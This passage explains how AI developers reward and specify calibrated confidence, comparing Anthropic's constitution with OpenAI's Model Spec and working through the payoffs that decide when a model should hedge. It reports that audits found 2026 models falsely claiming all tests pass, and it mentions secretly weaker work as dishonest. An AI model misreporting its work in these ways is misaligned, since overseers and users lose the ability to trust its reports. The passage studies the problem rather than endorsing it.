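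This kind of reward needs a result to check the claim against, which exists for "all tests pass" but not for "this letter is excellent". A developer could ask the model to predict the user's rating and penalise the error, but the prediction would have to be hidden from the user, because if assimilation is at work, seeing a high prediction would help raise the rating. Users also read words rather than percentages, so the developer has to decide what probability a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" stands for, and readers may interpret it differently.

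### What do developers ask of their models?

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to be honest about what it did and did not do and about any mistakes it made. Anthropic considers it dishonest for Claude to secretly deliver weaker work while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which covers ChatGPT, focuses more on what the user will do with the information. Under its 2025 versions, models should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect the user's behaviour, especially when the stakes are high. They should also be open about their confidence, abilities, actions and errors. Both documents support the same reply for the tax answer with a certain deadline and a doubtful fee. But OpenAI's wording gives a model more room to leave out doubts that make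 no practical difference, which keeps answers easier to read.

Both documents prohibit a model from falsely claiming that all tests pass, but audits and the companies' own testing have found such claims in their 2026 models. A written rule affects ratings only to the extent that training makes the model follow it, which depends on how heavily training weights each kind of error.

The first draft of the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If a developer values these at 1, 0.6, 0, −0.4 and −2, the model does best by answering confidently when it has more than an 80% chance of being right, hedging between 40% and 80%, and declining to answer below 40%. If a confident wrong answer is instead valued at −0.6, perhaps because raters seldom notice the error,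 the ranking stays the same but hedging is never the best choice, and the model should answer confidently whenever its chance of being right is above 37.5%.
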